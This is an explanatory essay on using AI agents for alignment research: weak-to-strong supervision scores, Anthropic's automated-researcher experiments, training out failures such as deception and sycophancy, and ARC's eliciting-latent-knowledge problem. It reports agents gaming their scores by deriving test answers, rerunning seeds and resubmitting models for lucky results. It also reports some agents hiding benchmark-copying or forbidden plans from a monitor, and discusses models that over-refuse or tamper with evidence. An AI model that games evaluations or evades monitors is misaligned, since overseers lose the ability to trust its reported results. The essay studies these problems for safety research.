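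Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against test-awareness along with 70 new scenarios. Dish, an add-on to the next version, runs the model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*. More realistic tests are harder for a model to spot, but developers will probably have to keep adding realism as models improve.

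### Red-teaming and the five sorting questions

A single attempt takes a person minutes. A whole search has no natural end, so its length is harder to state. AISI's experts took several hours to find a universal jailbreak on the better-protected models, but a search for something that doesn't exist continues until the budget runs out.

A red-teamer sees within minutes that an attack has worked, but learns about a failure they missed only if someone else finds it, perhaps after millions of people have started using the model.

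Judge models do most of the checking, and people read the most important responses. Checking is most certain in audits where researchers planted the problem, because they already know the answer, though it is still less certain than a unit test.

Error rates measured on one set of answers don't carry over to another, as the three very different results for Llama Guard show, so a team needs to grade a fresh sample by hand whenever it changes the attack or the model. The best estimate of how much audits miss comes from planted behaviours, and even with good tools an agent may miss nearly half of those.

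A search succeeds when it turns up a confirmed failure, because developers then have a specific problem to fix. A clean result shows only that certain people or agents did not find a failure with the tools and limited time they had. No grader can settle the separate question of whether many clean results together justify judging a model safe.

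## Weak-to-strong supervision as a problem with a score

Some alignment problems come with a single number that measures how close a method is to a solution, whereas a red-team search has no natural end. Researchers can give AI agents such a problem in full, from the first idea to the last experiment. The best-documented example is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a capable model is trained with labels from a much less capable one.

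Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Developers train today's models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. A future model might write a million lines of code that nobody can follow. Researchers can't experiment on that model yet, so OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the future system.

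A large model trained on a small model's labels could outperform the small model, because it has probably already learned a good deal about the task from its original training text. If so, the labels only need to show it what the task is. But it might instead learn to copy the labels, including their mistakes.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
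2. Have the teacher label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the most that anyone expects of the student.

A program measures all three models on the same test questions and calculates the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

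Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student at 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of those points and scores 0.23. A student at 79.4% has recovered 19.4 and scores 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

The score is noisier when the gap is small. With a 20-point gap, one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.05, but with a 4-point gap it changes the score by 0.25, so a few lucky answers could look like a large improvement.

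The score also depends on which accuracy counts as zero. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other later studies kept the original formula, which counts from the teacher's accuracy, but *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) counts from the untrained student's. In one of its tests, on general-knowledge questions, the teacher scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8% and the student trained on correct labels 81.2%. Training on a random selection of the teacher's labels raised the student to 74.7%. That is 12% of the possible improvement by the *Trust Functions* formula. The PGR would be 0.83, but it would have been 0.81 without any training. A high PGR therefore means little without the untrained student's accuracy on the same questions.

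The problem has very fast feedback because any pair of models will do, including small ones, and no person has to rate anything. Progress was still uneven. With a GPT-2-level teacher, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap to GPT-4 on standard language tasks, and nearly 80% after adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions. They usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The research group EleutherAI later tried several modifications on small open models, and only the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently.

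### Nine agents and 800 hours

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to automate work on this problem. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The team chose them because the gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

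It built three sets of two-way questions. Each has test questions like those used for training and others from a different or harder source.

| Task | Training and similar test questions | Different or harder test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Say whether a maths answer is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
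| Say whether a program is right | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat questions. Their best PGR was 0.23.

Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own sandbox and working code for the earlier methods, and they could share findings on a forum and code in a common store. The sandboxes contained no correct labels. An agent could send its predictions to a separate scoring service as often as it liked and get back a PGR. Nobody told the agents what steps to follow. After five more days, and 800 hours of work added up across the agents, the best PGR was 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

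The comparison with people is rough. At eight hours a day, two researchers working for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. People can also probably do much better than 0.23. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels was right, and kept only the most trustworthy labels. In five of eight general-knowledge settings, students trained on these labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on correct labels, and in one they were better. The method needs some correct labels from a related dataset, and the questions were different, so this result can't be ranked against the 0.23.

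The 800 hours are also not a time horizon, because the project looks more like a long series of short experiments than one very long task. If each agent did one full-length training run at a time without a break, 800 hours would fit about 400 runs. The agents did build on each other's findings, though, so they weren't just repeating the same small job.

### A method that corrects the teacher's labels

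Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. One that scored 0.78, called EM Posterior, estimates how far to trust the teacher on each question:

1. Ask the large model, before any training, which of the two replies is better. Use several wordings and both orders, and average the strength of its preference. This gives a first guess at the answer.
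2. Estimate how often the teacher is right on questions of this kind. The clues are the teacher's confidence, how strong and how stable the large model's preference is, and whether the two models agree. The method needs no correct labels for this, because it looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
3. Combine the first guess and the teacher's label into a new label, using Bayes' rule.
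4. Fine-tune the large model on the new labels, use its improved predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

Here is an invented case. The large model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such questions, the chance that A is better becomes

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

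The new label therefore favours A, although the teacher chose B. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 0.31 and the label would stay B. The method can overrule an unreliable teacher only when the large model assigns a clearly higher probability to the other answer. If the large model gave A only a 52% chance, the label would be B even with the 60% teacher.

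The researchers found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and report that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. The methods grew more complex as the score rose early on, but their complexity then stayed almost flat as the score kept rising. The researchers expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

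### Giving each agent a different direction

The nine agents behind the 0.97 result each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine, which started without suggestions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. That score was still almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

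To see why, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering, and measured how widely the agents were spread across them with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on one family, H is 0 bits, and if each works on a different one, H is about 3.2 bits. Without suggestions, entropy fell quickly as the agents converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, but the suggestions prevented this.

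In earlier development runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they rushed untested ideas into full training, whereas without one they tended to try a small experiment first. They also did worse with a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, many of which sounded principled but didn't work.

These lessons are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. The researchers didn't test the findings about workflows at full scale. The comparison of starting points used only one team per condition. Agents in a team share findings, so the nine agents aren't independent trials, and one lucky early discovery could improve the whole team's results.

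### Mathematics, coding and a production model

The researchers took two of the best methods from the chat questions and applied them to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but could not add or remove parts of a method. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the best score people had achieved on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

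This is the strongest evidence that the agents found something generally useful, at least in the best method, but it comes from two small models. The team then used Anthropic's production systems to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with EM Posterior on a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the method's first step, where Claude Sonnet 4's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels, much as in the 52% case above. They suspect that they asked the question badly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. Nobody has shown that this was the cause. Anthropic describes the method in this trial, EM Posterior, as the agents' most effective one, but its PGR in the research post is 0.78. So the trial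 doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would help a production model.

### Higher scores without a solution

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without getting the student to learn more from the teacher:

- Some used patterns in the data. The most common answer to a maths problem is usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher and have the student choose it.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs against tests and read off whether they worked.
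- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds and kept whichever model scored best.
- Agents used the scoring service's replies to work out the correct answers to individual test questions.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the team patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. The team had used the chat questions for the main search because those questions were the hardest to game.

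Choosing among seeds is the least dramatic of these and perhaps the hardest to police, because people do it too. If a method's PGR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 seeds will score about 0.09 above the method's average, even though the method hasn't improved. Burns and colleagues measured a similar effect in 2023 when they used correct labels only to decide when to stop training. This raised PGR by about 0.15 on language tasks, so they ruled it out as a valid method.

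Unlimited scoring has the same effect on a larger scale. The agents never saw the test labels directly, but they could adjust their methods after every score, so the test questions were no longer truly held out. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and it probably inflated the 0.97 somewhat.

Testing on harder questions did not expose every trick, because some of the accidental patterns held there too. For example, the most common answer can be a good guess on competition problems as well as on easier ones. The researchers therefore recommend that agents develop methods on several datasets at once and that people test the results on entirely new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed that advice in August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using several benchmarks per problem and another that the agents never saw.

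Even entirely new datasets can't show that a small model is a good stand-in for a person, so a method could pass on all of them and still fail with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues name two differences that could make the real problem harder. First, a future model may have learned so much about human behaviour that it can easily imitate its supervisors' mistakes, while today's students may not have learned as much about how small models err. Second, today's students were trained on vast amounts of text by people who could do the tasks correctly, and such text may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

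### Whether evaluation is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, by which they mean measures on which agents can improve without overfitting. Anthropic says only that this shift could happen.

The experiment supports the researchers' claims for this problem. Ideas and experiments cost $22 an hour, and much of the trouble came from scores that did not measure what the researchers wanted. The researchers also suggest that many attempts can make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

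But people had done a lot before the agents started. In 2023, they identified weak-to-strong supervision as a useful problem and invented its metric. They also built the datasets and removed obvious shortcuts, chose two models with a suitable gap between them, and wrote working versions of earlier methods. Bowkis and colleagues use weak-to-strong generalisation and its metric as examples of what agents would produce at a later stage of automation. They place this experiment at an early stage, in which people set the targets and judge whether a better score reflects real progress.

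The claim is easier to defend if designing evaluations includes all of that work. It then means that people still have to decide what is worth measuring and how, which is a large part of research. If designing evaluations means only building a good test for a question somebody has already chosen, there is evidence that evaluation isn't the only thing holding agents back.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing credit. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the original authors graded its two papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had warned the agent about many of the same faults while it worked. It mostly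 responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach, and it left more than half of its model budget unspent. Better criticism would not have helped much, because the agent made poor use of the good criticism it already had.

That study covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues class the weak-to-strong experiment with tasks that a program can score, and the contrast suggests that success on such tasks doesn't reliably predict success in research without a score. Wen's team, which includes Jan Leike, acknowledges that most alignment research can't be graded by its outcome.

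Anthropic also chose this problem because a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields might help train agents to judge fuzzier work that has no score, such as how to scope a research project, using people's imperfect judgments as the weak labels. But researchers need correct labels to measure the ceiling used in PGR. On tasks where nobody can reliably supply those labels, they could not calculate PGR and would have to trust the method because it had worked on other tasks.

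## Training away ten measured failures

The weak-to-strong experiment gave agents one problem with one score. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents ten problems, each a known kind of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. For each, the agents had to train the misbehaviour out of a small open model without making the model less capable. This task is closer to everyday alignment work than weak-to-strong supervision is, because a developer who finds that a new model is deceptive needs this kind of fix.

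### From literature survey to leaderboard

Each failure had its own team of agents, which worked as follows:

1. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the literature and write a shared survey, with enough detail in each entry to reproduce a published method.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the leaderboard, ranks a few ideas, and writes up the best one as a short paper without results.
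3. A monitor model reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or that trains on text from the agent or a larger model. A second monitor rejects code that differs from the written proposal.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and returns only totals.
6. The agent posts its result and code to a forum that the whole team can read, then begins again with a fresh session and a file of notes.

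A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped rising. Most teams proposed between 150 and 220 methods.

When there are too many methods to rerun, people can read the written proposals instead. An agent can't change its proposal after seeing the score, so it can't invent a new rationale for a lucky result. Without the ban on stronger teachers, an agent could have had Claude write well-behaved answers for the small model to copy, which would show little about how to fix a model that has no better teacher.

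In the April experiment, agents submitted predictions and worked out the correct answers from the scores. In this experiment, they had to submit a trained model and never saw a test question. Chen and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark. This slightly overstates the case, because repeated scoring on the same questions still allows some overfitting, as it did in April.

### Why the score is a geometric mean

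For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training has closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the 0.6 gap between its starting score and a perfect score of 1. Performance gap recovered instead measures the gap to the accuracy of a model trained on correct labels. Nobody knows whether a model with two billion parameters can reach a perfect score, so a low fraction may reflect the limits of the model as well as those of the method.

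Each failure has three to five benchmarks, or separate parts of a benchmark, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions:

G = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method's overall score is the geometric mean of its gains, so it gets no credit unless it improves every benchmark. Gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 score zero, although their ordinary average is 0.33. Uneven gains also score poorly. Gains of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63. The best method for sycophancy, or going along with a user's false belief, closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. It scored about 26% overall, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

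To check whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues had one team optimise a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test and 69.4% on the benchmark held out as the unseen test. On two other related tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Someone who had run only the held-out test would have concluded that the method generalised well.

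Three more teams each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark. On average, their winning methods left scores on unseen benchmarks almost unchanged. Scoring on a single benchmark also rewarded methods that refused too much. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43.1%.

### Choosing the benchmarks and the models

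People did this part before the agents started. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses, then applied four criteria:

- The answer labels are correct.
- The benchmark differs from the others for that failure in its subject, its data, its scoring or its format.
- Bad responses show the behaviour itself and are not misunderstandings of the question.
- It runs in about 30 minutes, or a faithful smaller version does.

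Inspecting a sample of labels is quick, but it catches large problems better than small ones. If an inspector checks 25 labels and finds no errors, they can rule out only an error rate above about 11%, at 95% confidence.

The team also chose the suitable model with the most room to improve, and a benchmark qualified only if the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. This makes gains easier to detect, but probably also easier to achieve than in a model whose developer has already worked hard on the same failure. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test questions, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points on a score of 50%. With the minimum of 25 questions, the margin is about 20 points.

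### Results on benchmarks, audits and larger models

| Failure | What the model does | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
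| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
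| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

On all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team then chose whichever of the leading methods did best on that benchmark for further tests. The chosen methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also made models safer in Petri's simulated conversations on almost every failure. Petri is the cleaner test because nobody had used it to choose the methods.

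Improvement in Petri varied a lot. Its judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1, the safest, to 10. For prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. One from the very bottom, which had still improved every benchmark slightly, made the model more deceptive than before. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they don't claim to know whether higher benchmark scores generally stop leading to better audit results.

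### How the best deception method works

Gemma-2-2B correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia when the question is plain. It may answer differently if a user offers a tip for the answer they want, or asks it to continue a passage that names Sydney. The winning method records the model's answer to the plain question, then adds such pressure to the question and trains the model to give the same answer.

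A model trained only in this way might learn to ignore or contradict anything a user adds. The method therefore includes pairs of passages that are identical except that one contains a false statement and the other a true one. The model has to correct the false one and continue the true one, so it must pay attention to whether the statement is true. Other examples reward it for following harmless formatting instructions. The dataset has about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and the small model wrote nearly all the target answers itself.

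Most of these ideas come from published work, and the agents contributed mostly details. They usually settled on the dominant approach in the literature for a given failure, and 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The results on sycophancy depended heavily on which training methods Chen and colleagues allowed. With only ordinary fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap using data the agents could construct freely, and 6.0% using unaltered public data. Allowing a training term that pulls the model's word probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself raised the result to 18.7%. With no restrictions, agents also adjusted the frozen copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, and reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run, so the small difference between 4.5% and 6.0% may be due to chance.

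### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented every idea and used it to train the target model with three random seeds.

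The agents' best method won on all seven failures. On average, a team of agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. That average includes two failures, reward hacking and social bias, on which every human idea scored zero, so the agents needed only one valid improvement to take the lead.

The comparison favored the agents, who could read each score and try again, while the researchers had one attempt and proposed a method without seeing any result. The geometric mean increases the agents' advantage, because an idea that improves two benchmarks but not the third scores zero. An agent can see which benchmark didn't improve and revise its method.

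Averages exaggerate the difference further. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six human ideas. But the 85% averages the best result from each run, while the 20% averages single attempts. The two best human ideas closed 68% and 51%, so the other four must have scored about zero. The best result in the agents' main run was 82%, compared with 68% for the best human idea, which used the same principle as the agents' winner.

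The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was. That error hardly matters on jailbreaks, where the agents led by 67% to 10%, but it would account for more than half of their 14-point leads on deception and sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, but think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. The costs support that division better than the scores do. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus the GPUs. One human idea that took eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

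In another test, 30 teams of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Every team had a survey full of human ideas, though, so this result doesn't show that such ideas are useless.

Varied starting points gave an advantage in April, but that comparison had only one team of each kind. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams of each kind on jailbreaks, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help. The ideas were more varied at first, but that difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The April advantage may have been partly luck, or variety may matter less on a problem with an established literature.

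### A loose check on capability

To check that a safety method hasn't made the model worse at other tasks, the evaluator tests every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one of these tests lies entirely below the original model's.

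With 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends more than 6 points either way, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when the score falls by nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

Knowledge scores mostly held up. Maths scores fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run and 5 in the social-bias run. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. One of those five was the deception run, even though its winning method included examples meant to protect instruction-following.

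No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but scores fell in all ten runs. If training had no effect on instruction-following, that would happen about once in a thousand times. The true odds are less extreme because the runs share prompts and some share a model, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 5-point drop from 70% with 80% power would take about 1,400 prompts, or somewhat fewer if the check compared the two models prompt by prompt.

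Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but these figures don't support that. The paper's first version said the methods preserved general capability, but the current version says they "largely" do.

A search that rewards only safety will tend to make a model as much less useful as the check permits. Two week-long runs on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, show this. Twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, and the evaluator rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. On the smaller model, the best accepted solution scored 21.6 out of 100 and only just met that limit, while the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 were for excessive refusal. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a model that scored more than twice as high on safety but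 was less useful.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Agents that align future systems may have to work on models stronger than themselves. To try this, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The checkpoint was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 on Epoch AI's capability index compared with 156 for Sonnet 5.

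The agent could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

That is impressive for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the small-model results. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment, but here it supplied the score that the agent was trying to raise, so the 65% may partly reflect fitting to Petri's scenarios and judge. Kutasov and colleagues had the same problem when they trained on test-like scenarios.

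The comparison with production training also measured only ten failures. Anthropic describes the dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but notes that its production work covers other failures, such as political bias. The checkpoint had already received some supervised alignment training. Extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks could undo the improvement, and nobody tested whether it would.

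### Cheating in 2.4% of methods

After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some cases fit more than one description:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
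- In 10, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor.
- In 8, it disguised a forbidden plan in its proposal.

None of the 39 became a reported result. Only one reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor found, so the true rate could be higher. The agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning, which made them easier to catch. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could manipulate the evaluation or report only its best runs.

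### Failures with no benchmark and failures that take days

The loop depends on someone having already measured the failure. Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are too new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so agents have no score to raise. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. They also propose a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Either could shorten the wait for a benchmark, but someone still has to trust the prediction or notice the first examples.

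Other failures may be measurable but slow to appear. An agent might behave well for an hour and cut corners on the third day of a project, and a researcher might need many such projects to estimate how often this happens. Most of these teams got at least 150 results in 48 hours. If each result took two days, five agents would get five in that time. More GPUs would allow more attempts at once, but agents couldn't use the results of one attempt to plan another that was running at the same time.

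Larger models also slow the loop. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, twelve agents had eight GPUs each and produced 340 scored models. Each result took about 47 GPU-hours, compared with half an hour of training in the main experiment.

Losing some attempts would not be a serious problem. In the ten main runs, scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter, or after about 40 methods for a typical team. A team limited to 40 attempts might therefore lose only a fifth of the gain. But these problems had a large literature to start from, and five attempts are far fewer than 40.

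Chen and colleagues worry that alignment progress will slow relative to progress in capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, though they don't expect it to stop. They propose models that forecast whether an experiment will work, and short tests that predict the results of long experiments. Both would let agents reserve slow experiments for their best ideas. But forecasts and short tests are proxies, so researchers would still have to run some long experiments to find out how often the proxies are wrong.

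## Research that has no quick check

In Chen and colleagues' work, agents needed a benchmark for every failure they trained away. Some alignment problems have no such benchmark because nobody can supply the right answers. One is getting a model to report the information it has when people can't check the report. Another is deciding, from all the available evidence, whether a new model is safe.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

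The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, named the reporting problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera would show for each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

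In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), an AI predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions meant to protect a diamond. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still appear to show the diamond in place. But to predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone. A solution to ELK would be a way of training the AI to report this.

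The obvious approach is to add a question-answering part, the reporter, and train it on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. But a reporter that translates what the model has worked out into human terms (a direct translator) would do no better in that training than one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video (a human simulator).

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
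|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No | No |
| Someone tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering hides a theft | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which people would label wrongly if it appeared in the training data. Training on the other rows does not favour the translator. If people make mistakes in those labels, training favours the simulator, because the simulator copies the mistakes.

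### Proposing a strategy and breaking it

The problem may arise only with very capable models, so ARC worked on paper. Its method is a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the strategy might fail, including how the model reasons.
3. The builder describes how a good reporter would behave in that situation.
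4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder either argues that the breaker's story doesn't hold together or proposes a new strategy.

A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows the answer is wrong. It doesn't have to be likely, because ARC wanted a strategy that would work in the worst case. ARC's concern was that a method good enough for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave too little time to find another.

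Christiano and colleagues play several rounds in their report:

| Builder's strategy | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on easy questions and hope that honesty carries over | The reporter simulates a person watching the video |
| Have one person run the vault and try to fool the others, then use that person's own labels | The reporter reasons as well as it can with human concepts. It finds any trick a person could devise, but misses tricks that depend on physics no person knows |
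| Have AI assistants teach people more science first | Training a network may find knowledge more cheaply than explainable science can, so people still lag behind |
| Have people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber" |

The last counterexample is ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts used to describe the world. In a mild case, the AI tracks what is at each point in space, and a simple rule uses this to work out what is inside the vault. In a severe case, nobody knows the rule or how to recognise it.

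A round of this builder-breaker game can be quick, since finding a counterexample takes thought but no computing. As in red-teaming, a good counterexample refutes a strategy, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the strategy works, because a better breaker might still find one. The results are also harder to check than in red-teaming, because builders and breakers have to agree that an argument works, while red-teamers can rerun a successful attack.

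### A contest with 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every known counterexample, even if it didn't solve the problem and a new counterexample could defeat it. The rules listed nine features of a hard case, such as tampering that no later action could reveal. ARC acknowledged that the rules weren't fully precise and kept the final decision for itself.

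The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. No proposal received the $50,000 reserved for the most promising new ideas. Holden Karnofsky, who was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board, submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000. He estimated that the work took 20 to 30 hours, and felt that he had come to understand the problem well but had made no substantive progress on it.

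Twenty to thirty hours is close to the time horizons of the best current models, and ARC could mark an entry within weeks. The contestants' work was therefore short and experts could judge it, but dozens of entries earned good marks without solving the problem.

### Where ELK stands in 2026

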